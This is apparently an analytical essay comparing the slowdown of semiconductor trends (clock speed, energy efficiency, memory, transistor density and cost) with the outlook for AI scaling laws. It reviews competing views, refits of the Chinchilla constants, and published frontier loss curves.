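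If a chip cannot run all its circuits at once, it makes sense to fill some of the area with circuits that do one job very efficiently. Graphics processors (GPUs) apply the same operation to many numbers at a time, which suits the matrix multiplications in neural networks. GPUs and other specialised chips are called accelerators. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, a policy paper by Maryam Cope for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the move to multicore chips and then accelerators as the end of "automatic" progress, because further gains required changes to the whole system.

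Accelerators have nevertheless improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI found that the speed of machine-learning chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Dedicated matrix circuits and less precise number formats added further gains. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports, for example, that the American supercomputer El Capitan runs 9.2 times faster on a mixed-precision benchmark than on the standard 64-bit one. But developers can halve the number of bits only a few times, because four halvings already take a 64-bit format down to 4 bits.

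*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, separates the contribution of smaller transistors from that of better design. It models the effect of moving a chip from the 12 nm generation to 3 nm. For a typical language model, 64% of the running time goes on arithmetic, which the smaller transistors speed up 14.5 times. Another 26% goes on moving data to and from memory, which they do not speed up. The overall speedup is at most 2.9 times, compared with the 8 times that three doublings would give. The real speedup may be smaller, since the article's model tended to overestimate speedups when tested on real chips.

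The article also models a specialised 12 nm design that outperforms Nvidia's 7 nm and 5 nm chips, so specialisation can make up for several generations of shrinking transistors. But much of that gain comes from moving away from general-purpose hardware, which a designer can do only once.

### Computations per joule

The trend in computing's energy efficiency is named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey (2010) said in a November talk that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, before computers used transistors. In the talk's alternative title, he promised "ever more amazing mobile computing devices in coming decades".

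The trend had slowed about ten years earlier, but Koomey's original work, published in 2011, fitted a single line through six decades of data, which hid the change. He explained in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not examined the years after 2000 in detail. When he re-analysed the same data, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period, and he attributed the change to the end of Dennard scaling. Data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 closely matched this slower rate. Over a decade, doubling every 1.6 years multiplies efficiency by 76, while doubling every 2.6 years multiplies it by 14.

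Later estimates are similar. Alberto Prieto and colleagues studied 9,682 supercomputers listed between 2008 and 2023 and found that energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years (reported in University of Granada, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*, 2024).

The efficiency of the best supercomputers has barely improved since then. The highest figure was 72.7 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and 73.28 in June 2026 (TOP500, *Green500 June 2026*, 2026). At the pace Prieto and colleagues found, it would have reached about 117 by then.

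This may not be another break in the underlying technology. Both leaders use the same Nvidia chip, and the November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). The ranking also measures 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips are designed for lower precision. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

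Whether Koomey's law still holds therefore depends partly on what counts as a computation. Koomey came to favour a different measure, efficiency in typical use, which includes the long periods when a computer is idle. Typical-use efficiency improved faster than efficiency at peak output from 2008 to 2016. AI developers have used more electricity to increase computation faster than efficiency has improved. As of 2025, the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year.

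### Memory cells

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor. Its price and capacity improved exponentially until about 2010 and then stagnated. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for a circuit to read, so its surface area cannot shrink along with the rest of the cell. Manufacturers have made capacitors taller and narrower instead, which gets harder with each generation.

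DRAM is still improving. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026) report in *ISSCC 2026* that the density of graphics memory rose from 0.192 gigabits per square millimetre on an older Samsung process to 0.412 on an SK Hynix process three generations newer. They expect a new design with vertical transistors to arrive late in the decade.

Processors also contain a faster kind of memory, SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell of transistors without a capacitor. SRAM used to shrink along with the rest of the chip. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that the SRAM cell in the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's main 3 nm process is 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at 5 nm, although transistor density across the chip rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. It estimates that SRAM would take up 17.6% of the area of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors at 16 nm, 22.5% at 5 nm and nearly 30% at 3 nm.

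Two years later the trend seemed to recover. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported that TSMC's 2 nm generation, N2, would shrink the cell to about 0.0175 square micrometres. But the cell still measured 0.021 when TSMC presented the design in February 2025 (LaPedus, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, 2025; IEEE Spectrum, *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities*, 2025). The cell had stayed the same size for three generations, and TSMC had instead raised memory density by about 10% by connecting more cells to each wire, which reduced the circuitry needed around them.

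Manufacturers of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, avoided this problem when they began stacking cells vertically. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's 321-layer process fits 44% more memory on a wafer than its 238-layer one. The newer process also needs 30% more manufacturing steps, so most of the extra capacity comes from the added steps.

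### Transistor density

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The number of transistors on a chip also depends on chip size, so density (transistors per square millimetre) is a better measure of how much transistors have shrunk.

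By 2021, transistor density had risen about 30 million-fold in fifty years, an average of one doubling every two years. Predictions that the trend was about to end were already an industry joke around 2000, and density then rose roughly another 300-fold. The warnings often identified serious engineering problems, but new materials, transistor shapes and manufacturing methods kept density rising. Given this record, a new warning deserved little weight unless it had better reasons than the earlier ones, though the record did not prove that the trend would last.

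The same figures also show a gradual slowdown. The later 300-fold rise, over about 21 years, is a doubling every two and a half years. The remaining 100,000-fold rise took place in the first three decades, a doubling about every 1.8 years. This difference is easy to miss on a chart that covers seven powers of ten.

The slowdown since then is much clearer. According to LaPedus, TSMC says chip density rises just over 15% from its 3 nm generation to N2. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) gives a density gain of up to 10% for the next process, A16, over an improved version of N2. At 15% per generation, density takes five generations to double. LaPedus puts the time between generations at 24 to 36 months, up from 18 to 24, so a doubling would take 10 to 15 years.

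In 2021, an extrapolation from the industry's roadmap projected another 20-fold increase in the density of graphics processors by about 2028. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 7 nm to 3 nm increases density by a factor of 2.9, and the gains for N2 and A16 raise that to about 3.6. Wong and colleagues write that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl". They add that the industry has a long history of proving its doubters wrong, and they describe several promising technologies, including stacked transistors.

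### Cost per transistor

Moore's 1965 article was as much about the cost of transistors as about their number. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing an area of silicon divided by the number of transistors in that area, so it falls only if density rises faster than the cost per area. *Defying Moore* gives these estimates relative to the 12 nm generation. They draw on more than one earlier study and do not multiply out exactly.

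| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Transistor cost | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The cost fell by 38% between 12 nm and 7 nm but by only 4% between 5 nm and 3 nm. The headline of 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates the end of falling costs earlier, to the 28 nm generation about a decade ago. Estimates differ because outsiders have to piece these costs together.

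The industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson had championed Moore's law for over forty years, but he gave it up in October 2025 in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025). His reason was that the price of a given area of wafer was rising faster than density. This does not contradict the density record up to 2021, because transistors can keep shrinking after they stop getting cheaper.

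According to Hutcheson, in *Moore's Law broken?*, Moore said in the 1990s that his law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%. Reported price increases for the newest processes exceed that. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer, about $30,000 for N2 and up to $45,000 for A16. N2 fits 15% more transistors per area, so each transistor is 30% to 45% more expensive for the customer than at 3 nm. These prices come from press reports and include TSMC's profit.

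Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimated manufacturing cost directly. In his firm's model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, though he is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures. He says costs had been nearly flat for several generations before they began to rise, and that chipmakers might have slowed down drastically if AI companies had not been willing to pay.

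Rising costs have also caused false alarms. About twenty years ago, Hutcheson warned that research spending was growing by 12% a year and chip sales by only 6%, so research would consume 40% of revenue by 2020. Hutcheson (2025) recalls in *The R&D Crisis redux* that companies avoided this by sharing research and merging. He now thinks the industry could be facing a similar problem.

### Candidate warning signs

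Five signs appeared before breaks in these trends. Each also appeared when a trend continued, so none is enough on its own to predict a break.

- A neglected term grows. Leakage was a negligible part of a chip's power until it grew large enough to end voltage scaling. Tunnelling through the gate insulator grew exponentially too, but a new material brought it under control.
- A quantity cannot shrink. The thermal voltage stopped the threshold voltage from falling, and the charge a capacitor must hold preceded the stall in DRAM. The supposed 100-nanometre minimum for insulators in the 1970s was a false alarm. A limit set by a constant of nature deserves more weight than one set by a particular material or layout.
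- Practice departs from the recipe while the headline figure holds. In the 1990s, designers doubled clock speeds each generation by doing less work per cycle, while power density climbed, and clock speeds later stalled. But chipmakers had also ignored Dennard's voltage rule for some 15 years at 5 volts without ending progress. SRAM is a current case, since its density rose at N2 although its cells did not shrink.
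- The cost of each step rises. Wafer prices climbed for several generations before the cost per transistor turned upward. Hutcheson's earlier warning about research spending was a false alarm because companies found a way to share the cost.
- A roadmap requires something that nobody knows how to make. The "red brick wall" in the 1999 roadmap stood at the 100 nm generation, close to where voltage and clock speed stopped scaling. For transistor density, the same wall was a false alarm.

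## Three views of what the precedent implies for AI

Some researchers expect AI scaling to disappoint, as clock speeds did. Others expect new sources of progress to take over when an old one flattens, as multicore chips and accelerators did. A third view is that the comparison with chips is misleading, because Dennard's rule came from physics and a neural scaling law is a statistical fit.

### The case that scaling will disappoint

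The philosopher Toby Ord built his case on the scaling laws themselves in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He started from the 2020 exponent for compute, 0.050, and defined accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as compute to the power 1/20, which means that

compute = constant × accuracy²⁰

Doubling accuracy, meaning halving the loss, takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. This is hard to see in the well-known charts because both axes are logarithmic and cover very different ranges. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. At the 2020 exponent, each increase lowers the loss by 19%.

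Ord estimated the yearly gain from better algorithms at a factor of about three, but argued that they do not change the scaling law's exponent. After a year of such progress, a developer needs less compute to reach a given loss, but still needs a million times more compute to halve it.

He called the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling", but he did not conclude that scaling had failed. Developers had a lot of room to increase compute, and a model's economic value may rise much faster than its accuracy. Progress has therefore been impressive over time, though not per unit of compute.

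### A million times the compute, or ninety

The 2022 formula seems to give a much milder answer. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. At the best balance, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives in general form:

exponent = α × β / (α + β)

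With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 this is 0.154. Halving the avoidable loss then takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute.

The million-fold increase halves the whole loss, including any part that no model can remove, while the ninety-fold increase halves only the part above the floor of 1.69. Under the 2022 formula, scaling cannot halve a whole loss that is already below 3.38, because the result would be below that floor.

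The table starts both formulas at Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94 and multiplies compute by 90 three times.

| Compute | Loss, 2020 exponent | Loss, 2022 formula | Avoidable part, 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 90 times | 1.55 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 8,100 times | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| 730,000 times | 0.99 | 1.72 | 0.03 |

The two papers used different text and tokenizers, so the table compares the shapes of the formulas and is not a forecast. The formula that gives the figure of a million is the more optimistic one at large scale, and its predicted loss falls below the 2022 floor after only a 16-fold increase in compute. The floor explains only part of the difference between the exponents, since the two teams also trained their models differently.

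In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving the error "that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute, without distinguishing the whole loss from the part a better model could remove. His figure is right for the whole loss under the 2020 formula. For the removable part, the 2022 fit gives about 90 times as much compute.

Ninety is still a large number, and each step removes half as many nats as the last. But equal reductions in nats may not be equally valuable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small decrease in that distance might significantly improve quality.

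### What diminishing returns do to a lead

Three researchers at MIT used the same arithmetic to ask how long a rich developer can stay ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared two developers that each start with a $1,000 training budget. One never raises it. The other multiplies it by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Loss depends on compute C, counted in operations, as

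L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

At the start, $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which leaves both models with an avoidable loss of 0.85. The gap between them widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the larger developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much as the smaller one.

The result assumes that the small developer gets every improvement in algorithms for free. It also concerns predicting a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether it would hold for models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data (text that models generate), because those methods change what a model learns as well as how well it learns. They found that, among models with similar prices per token, benchmark scores had moved closer to the best available, but their data on training budgets were inconclusive.

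A year later the same group narrowed the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They proved that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark score that stops at 100%, but need not close on a measure without one. Their example is a task made of independent steps, each with the same chance of an error. A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles that length, so at 0.5% it is 138 steps.

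Each reduction in error rate is smaller than the last, falling from 0.5 percentage points to 0.25, while each gain in task length is larger. Diminishing returns in loss therefore do not by themselves imply diminishing returns in what a model can do. This considerably weakens the first position as a claim about ability, though each step still costs as much as before.

### Small models that beat large ones

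The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

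Hooker credited much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training small models on the output of larger ones, having models reason step by step, and letting them look up documents. She expected future gains to come more from computation at the time of answering, synthetic data, and better interfaces than from additional parameters.

Her comparisons are by parameter count, however, and the 2022 formula predicts that a small model can beat a much larger one if it trains on enough data. According to the formula, a model with 176 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, a typical token count before Chinchilla, has an avoidable loss of 0.31. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches the same loss with about 2.6 trillion tokens and about 40% of the compute. Her results are therefore good evidence against judging a model by its size, but not against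 the law relating loss to size and data.

Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, while results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent". When researchers call an ability emergent because it appears suddenly at some scale, they are in effect admitting that the law did not predict it.

### How long compute can keep growing

Diminishing returns matter less while compute grows quickly. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that the compute of frontier training systems was rising about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys was rising only about 1.4-fold a year. Spending therefore has to grow about 2.5-fold a year, which no company can keep up for long.

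The table shows how many years it takes to halve the avoidable loss, using the 2022 exponent. The last column adds the MIT group's 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms.

| | Growth in compute per year | Years, same algorithms | Years, improving algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 3.55 times | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Only price-performance improves | 1.4 times | 13.4 | 3.3 |

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow by a factor of almost four without better algorithms, but by a factor of less than two with them. The second figure may be too low, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

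Epoch AI expected construction delays to slow the growth of compute before money ran out. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A data centre costing several billion dollars takes one to two years to build, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between the decision to invest and the first returns, and cautious investors wait for those returns before they fund the next step. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

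Builders can beat such estimates. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when two years is typical. Epoch AI's estimate also covers a company's total compute, so a company could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving training a bigger share. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* puts the turning point later, between 2029 and 2031, when a company would be spending at least $50 billion a year on training compute. After that, pretraining compute would grow little faster than price-performance improves.

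Such a slowdown would end the trend over time without breaking a scaling law.

### The case that another curve takes over

In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) at the research firm SemiAnalysis explicitly compared AI scaling with the history of chips. The piece appeared in December 2024, when press reports suggested that larger models were falling short of expectations. They argued that anyone who judged processors mainly by clock speed would conclude that computing had not advanced since Dennard scaling ended. Chipmakers had in fact moved to multiple cores, then to advanced packaging and to fast networks that let many chips work as one. Patel and colleagues thought commentators who declared scaling dead were repeating the mistake of computer enthusiasts in 2004.

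They expected pretraining to become one source of improvement among several. Developers could also use compute for synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when a model answers. These methods can build on one another. To make training data for programming, for example, a developer has a model write many programs, runs them against tests and keeps those that pass. This uses compute to produce data, which helps because the supply of human-written text grows more slowly than compute.

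Their best example was Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had finished but not released. They reported that Anthropic used it to generate data and judge answers while training the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet improved significantly and cost about the same to run. Opus's absence looked to outsiders like a failure of scaling.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. The AI publication Transformer reported a similar explanation for this: data centres for the next increase in scale took time to build, and researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

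Patel and colleagues also pointed to the enormous sums companies were investing. That is weak evidence, since Intel was also investing heavily when it projected 20 GHz processors. Stronger support came later, as reasoning models improved quickly and the loss of OpenAI's base models fell faster in 2026 than before.

The chip precedent is less comforting than they suggested, because extra cores and accelerators did not speed up every program the way faster clocks had. A forecaster in 2004 who expected programs that ran on one core to keep speeding up at the old pace would have been badly wrong.

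A replacement can also slow down after fast early growth. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the compute used for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every few months because it began from a small base. Suppose it starts at 1% of a developer's training compute. Two tenfold increases bring it to the size of the whole budget, after which it can grow only as fast as that budget, about fourfold a year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early growth would mistake the shift of resources into a new method for the method's lasting rate of progress.

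### The case that the comparison misleads

Engineers could use the thermal voltage to calculate roughly where Dennard scaling would fail. No known constant allows a similar calculation for pretraining loss. The only established limit is the entropy of text, which the 2022 formula already accounts for with its floor of 1.69, so a model whose loss approaches that floor is still following the law.

Theory offers some reasons to expect the curve to continue. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan explained the exponent by the structure of the data. Natural data vary in far fewer independent ways than their raw format allows, and this smaller number is the data's intrinsic dimension, d. A network approximates the right answer by dividing this d-dimensional space into small regions and fitting a simple function in each.

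If the function in each region is roughly linear, halving the width of the regions cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error, which stands in for the loss, to a sixteenth. But halving the width in all d dimensions takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. The avoidable loss therefore falls as

loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

If the 2020 exponent of 0.076 for model size came from this mechanism, the intrinsic dimension would be about 53. Returns would be poor because the space has many dimensions, and they would stay equally poor at every scale where the mechanism applies. In *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues distinguished this regime from one in which the model or dataset is already large and the remaining error comes from random variation. In that second regime, the exponent is 1 regardless of the data's structure.

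Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, which Gundlach and colleagues used to explain their own result. In this account, predicting text takes many separate skills, some needed constantly and others rarely. Larger models learn more of them, starting with the most common. If the frequency of skills follows a power law, so does the loss that remains after a model has learned the most common ones. Elementary arithmetic, for example, might affect very few tokens, but a model has to learn its rules to predict those tokens.

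The exponents might also improve. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their fitted values, 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, with a theoretical benchmark of 0.5 for both, and urged developers to raise them. If both reached 0.5, the exponent for compute would be 0.25, and halving the avoidable loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 90. The benchmark comes from simplified theory, and no developer has shown how to reach it, but it means that a break from the current trend could make progress faster.

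There is also little evidence of an approaching limit. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* described doubts about scaling as mostly a hunch that such a crude method could not produce superintelligence.

### Why an unexplained fit may deserve less trust

The absence of a known limit is reassuring only if people would know about a limit in advance. Engineers could learn from Dennard's derivation which conditions to watch. For neural scaling laws, several theories can produce a power law in loss, and they imply different ways for it to end. If the law reflects the dimension of the data, a change in the data could alter it, and if it reflects how frequently skills occur, it could bend where the distribution of those frequencies bends. A good fit to past losses is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

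Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that underlies the formulas as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. Real gases depart from the ideal law at high pressure, and physicists can explain when because they understand the molecules. Researchers have no comparable account of language models, so they risk relying on the formulas where they no longer hold.

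According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), scaling laws lack the centuries of precise experiment that support physical laws. Their exponents can depend on how developers prepare the data and on how the network learns. Even the power-law form may be an artefact of fitting too few alternative forms. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds that the promised predictability of performance at large scale has been hard to achieve.

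The 2020 scaling laws could not hold indefinitely, because two of their formulas eventually contradict each other. Under the laws' recipe for efficient training, data grows only as about the 0.26 power of compute. At that rate, the loss falls more slowly under the formula for limited data than under the formula for compute. Kaplan and colleagues expected the laws to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way.

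By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 3,500 petaflop/s-days later that year, and GPT-4 about 230,000. Developers trained past the predicted point because they had switched to recipes with much more data, which removed the contradiction. So the third position is too strong if it means that nobody can see limits in a fitted law. But the limit applied to one recipe, much as the tunnelling limit applied to one insulating material, and a better recipe avoided it.

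### Questions that divide the three views

A bend in the loss law toward smaller gains from scale would count against people who trust the fit. Ord's argument needs only a small exponent, so a straight line would not refute it, but a bend toward larger gains would. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work from their group in which much algorithmic progress brings larger gains at larger scale. This amounts to a better exponent and contradicts Ord's claim that algorithms change only the constant. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curve in their data, so projections from small models differed from projections from larger ones.

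In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separated the claim that error falls as a power law of compute from the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. An experiment can refute the first claim, but they argued that none can refute the second, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Anyone who uses falling error to forecast abilities therefore needs a more precise claim.

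Gundlach and colleagues considered a model in which computation at the time of answering simply substitutes for training compute, so longer reasoning moves a developer along the same curve of diminishing returns. The optimistic view that the replacements can sustain progress requires more than this, such as reinforcement learning that teaches skills human text does not contain.

The three positions concern loss and ability, and none of them implies an answer to whether safety-relevant behaviour follows a scaling law. Hooker (2024) raised a related question in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which is whether a model's risks change at some particular amount of compute. Even a smooth trend in behaviour could mislead, because, as Fogelson and colleagues point out, the harm from each incident may grow as models become more capable. If the rate of misbehaviour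 halves every year while the harm per incident triples, the expected harm still rises by 50% a year.

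## Whether pretraining loss still follows its law

No published measurement shows pretraining loss departing from a power law in compute. But the most important recent charts, from OpenAI and Anthropic, plot loss against date rather than compute, so they cannot reveal a departure. Researchers have learned more from the smaller experiments behind the law, which they have used to correct its constants and find terms that early versions left out.

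### Corrections to the constants

Following the 2020 advice to spend most extra compute on a larger model wasted compute. DeepMind trained Gopher while that advice was current. A model with a good balance of size and training data would have reached the same loss with half the compute, according to the refitted constants given below.

Hoffmann and colleagues now seem to have been mostly wrong to blame the learning-rate schedule for the bad advice. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found three other causes. Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used in the last layer, which calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary and accounts for a large share of a small model's total compute. The team had also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs and had not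 retuned the training settings for each model size. After correcting these problems, Porian and colleagues got Hoffmann's answer without a carefully matched schedule.

The 2022 paper also contained an error. Its team estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways, and the third, fitting the equation for L(N, D), disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the paper's charts and refitted the equation. The original fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the numbers small enough to meet the program's test for convergence. The published uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow. Ranges that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

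| | 2022 constants | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α (model size) | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and β (data) | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Best model for Chinchilla's compute | 41 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Compute needed to halve the avoidable loss | about 90 times | about 49 times |

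If the refit is right, the error in the 2022 constants would have led a developer to use only about 13% more training compute than the best model with the same loss needs. DeepMind avoided even that increase, since Chinchilla's size of 70 billion parameters agrees with the other two methods. Rounding the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28, as most people quote them, distorts the result almost as much, reducing the calculated best model size from 41 billion parameters to 32 billion.

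The difference between the two fits matters more for forecasting. Under the 2022 constants, multiplying Chinchilla's compute by 90 lowers the predicted loss to 1.81. Under the refit, the same increase gives 1.89, and no amount of compute reaches 1.81 because the floor, E, is above that value. The part of the loss above the floor is smaller in the refit and shrinks faster as compute grows. Some of the refit's constants are still imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.03 on E and more than half the estimated value on B.

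In both cases the models had behaved the same way all along, and the mistake lay in how researchers measured or fitted them.

### Repeated data and low precision

The early scaling laws, like early transistor designs, left out some effects that did not matter at the time. They assumed that a model is trained on each piece of text about once, and that rounding the numbers it stores and multiplies has a negligible effect.

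Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) dropped the first assumption in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models, some of them on the same text many times over, and replaced the number of tokens in the loss formula with an effective number:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes over the data are equivalent to one pass over 3.7U unique tokens, so a little repetition is almost as good as fresh text. Forty passes are equivalent to only about 15U, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4U.

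This term can have little effect for years and then quickly become a limit. Suppose a developer has already used all its text once, and its compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as in Nesov's estimate. Under a balanced recipe, it then needs about 1.9 times as much data each year as the year before. After four years it needs the equivalent of 12.6 times its original data, which takes about 23 passes over the text. After five years it needs nearly 24 times, which is more than any amount of repetition can supply.

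Later work has softened the limit. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, found that models overfit repeated text partly because developers use too little weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. Combining it with averaging the predictions of several models matched the baseline with about a fifth of the data. The result shows that the constant in the formula depends on the method, but the datasets had only around 200 million tokens, so it is weaker evidence of how much a frontier developer could change that constant.

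The second assumption concerns numerical precision. Kumar and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Precision*, 2024) fitted scaling laws to more than 465 training runs and found that training in fewer bits acts like removing parameters. They also found that compressing a model to fewer bits after training separately raises its loss. The increase grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, so beyond some point, more training data makes the compressed model worse.

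Of the neglected terms, this one is most like leakage, because following current practice makes it grow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Jerry Han write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to the 2022 recipe. Developers overtrain deliberately because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

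But the penalty also falls exponentially as the number of bits increases, so a developer can remove most of it by keeping a few more bits. Chipmakers could not adjust the thermal voltage in this way. Developers can also train in low precision from the start. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4-bit arithmetic and came close to the results of an 8-bit version. Precision therefore limits how far developers can reduce the resources each operation uses, but it doesn't set a minimum for the loss. Data is the more serious constraint, because nobody knows how to make more human-written text.

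### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

The experiments on repetition and precision used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Outsiders had almost no data on frontier models until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record. It covers 13 models, all tested on a fixed, held-out sample of the company's own code. The table gives some of the values, as listed by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

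| OpenAI model | Released | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 |

These values are far below the fitted floors of 1.69 and 1.82, but they don't contradict them, because code is much more predictable than general web text and so has a lower floor. Nobody knows where that floor is. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes this and adds that near the floor a small drop in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence.

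METR fitted two lines, with the break in February 2026, and found the later decline about seven times as steep as the earlier one. It has since widened this estimate to four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

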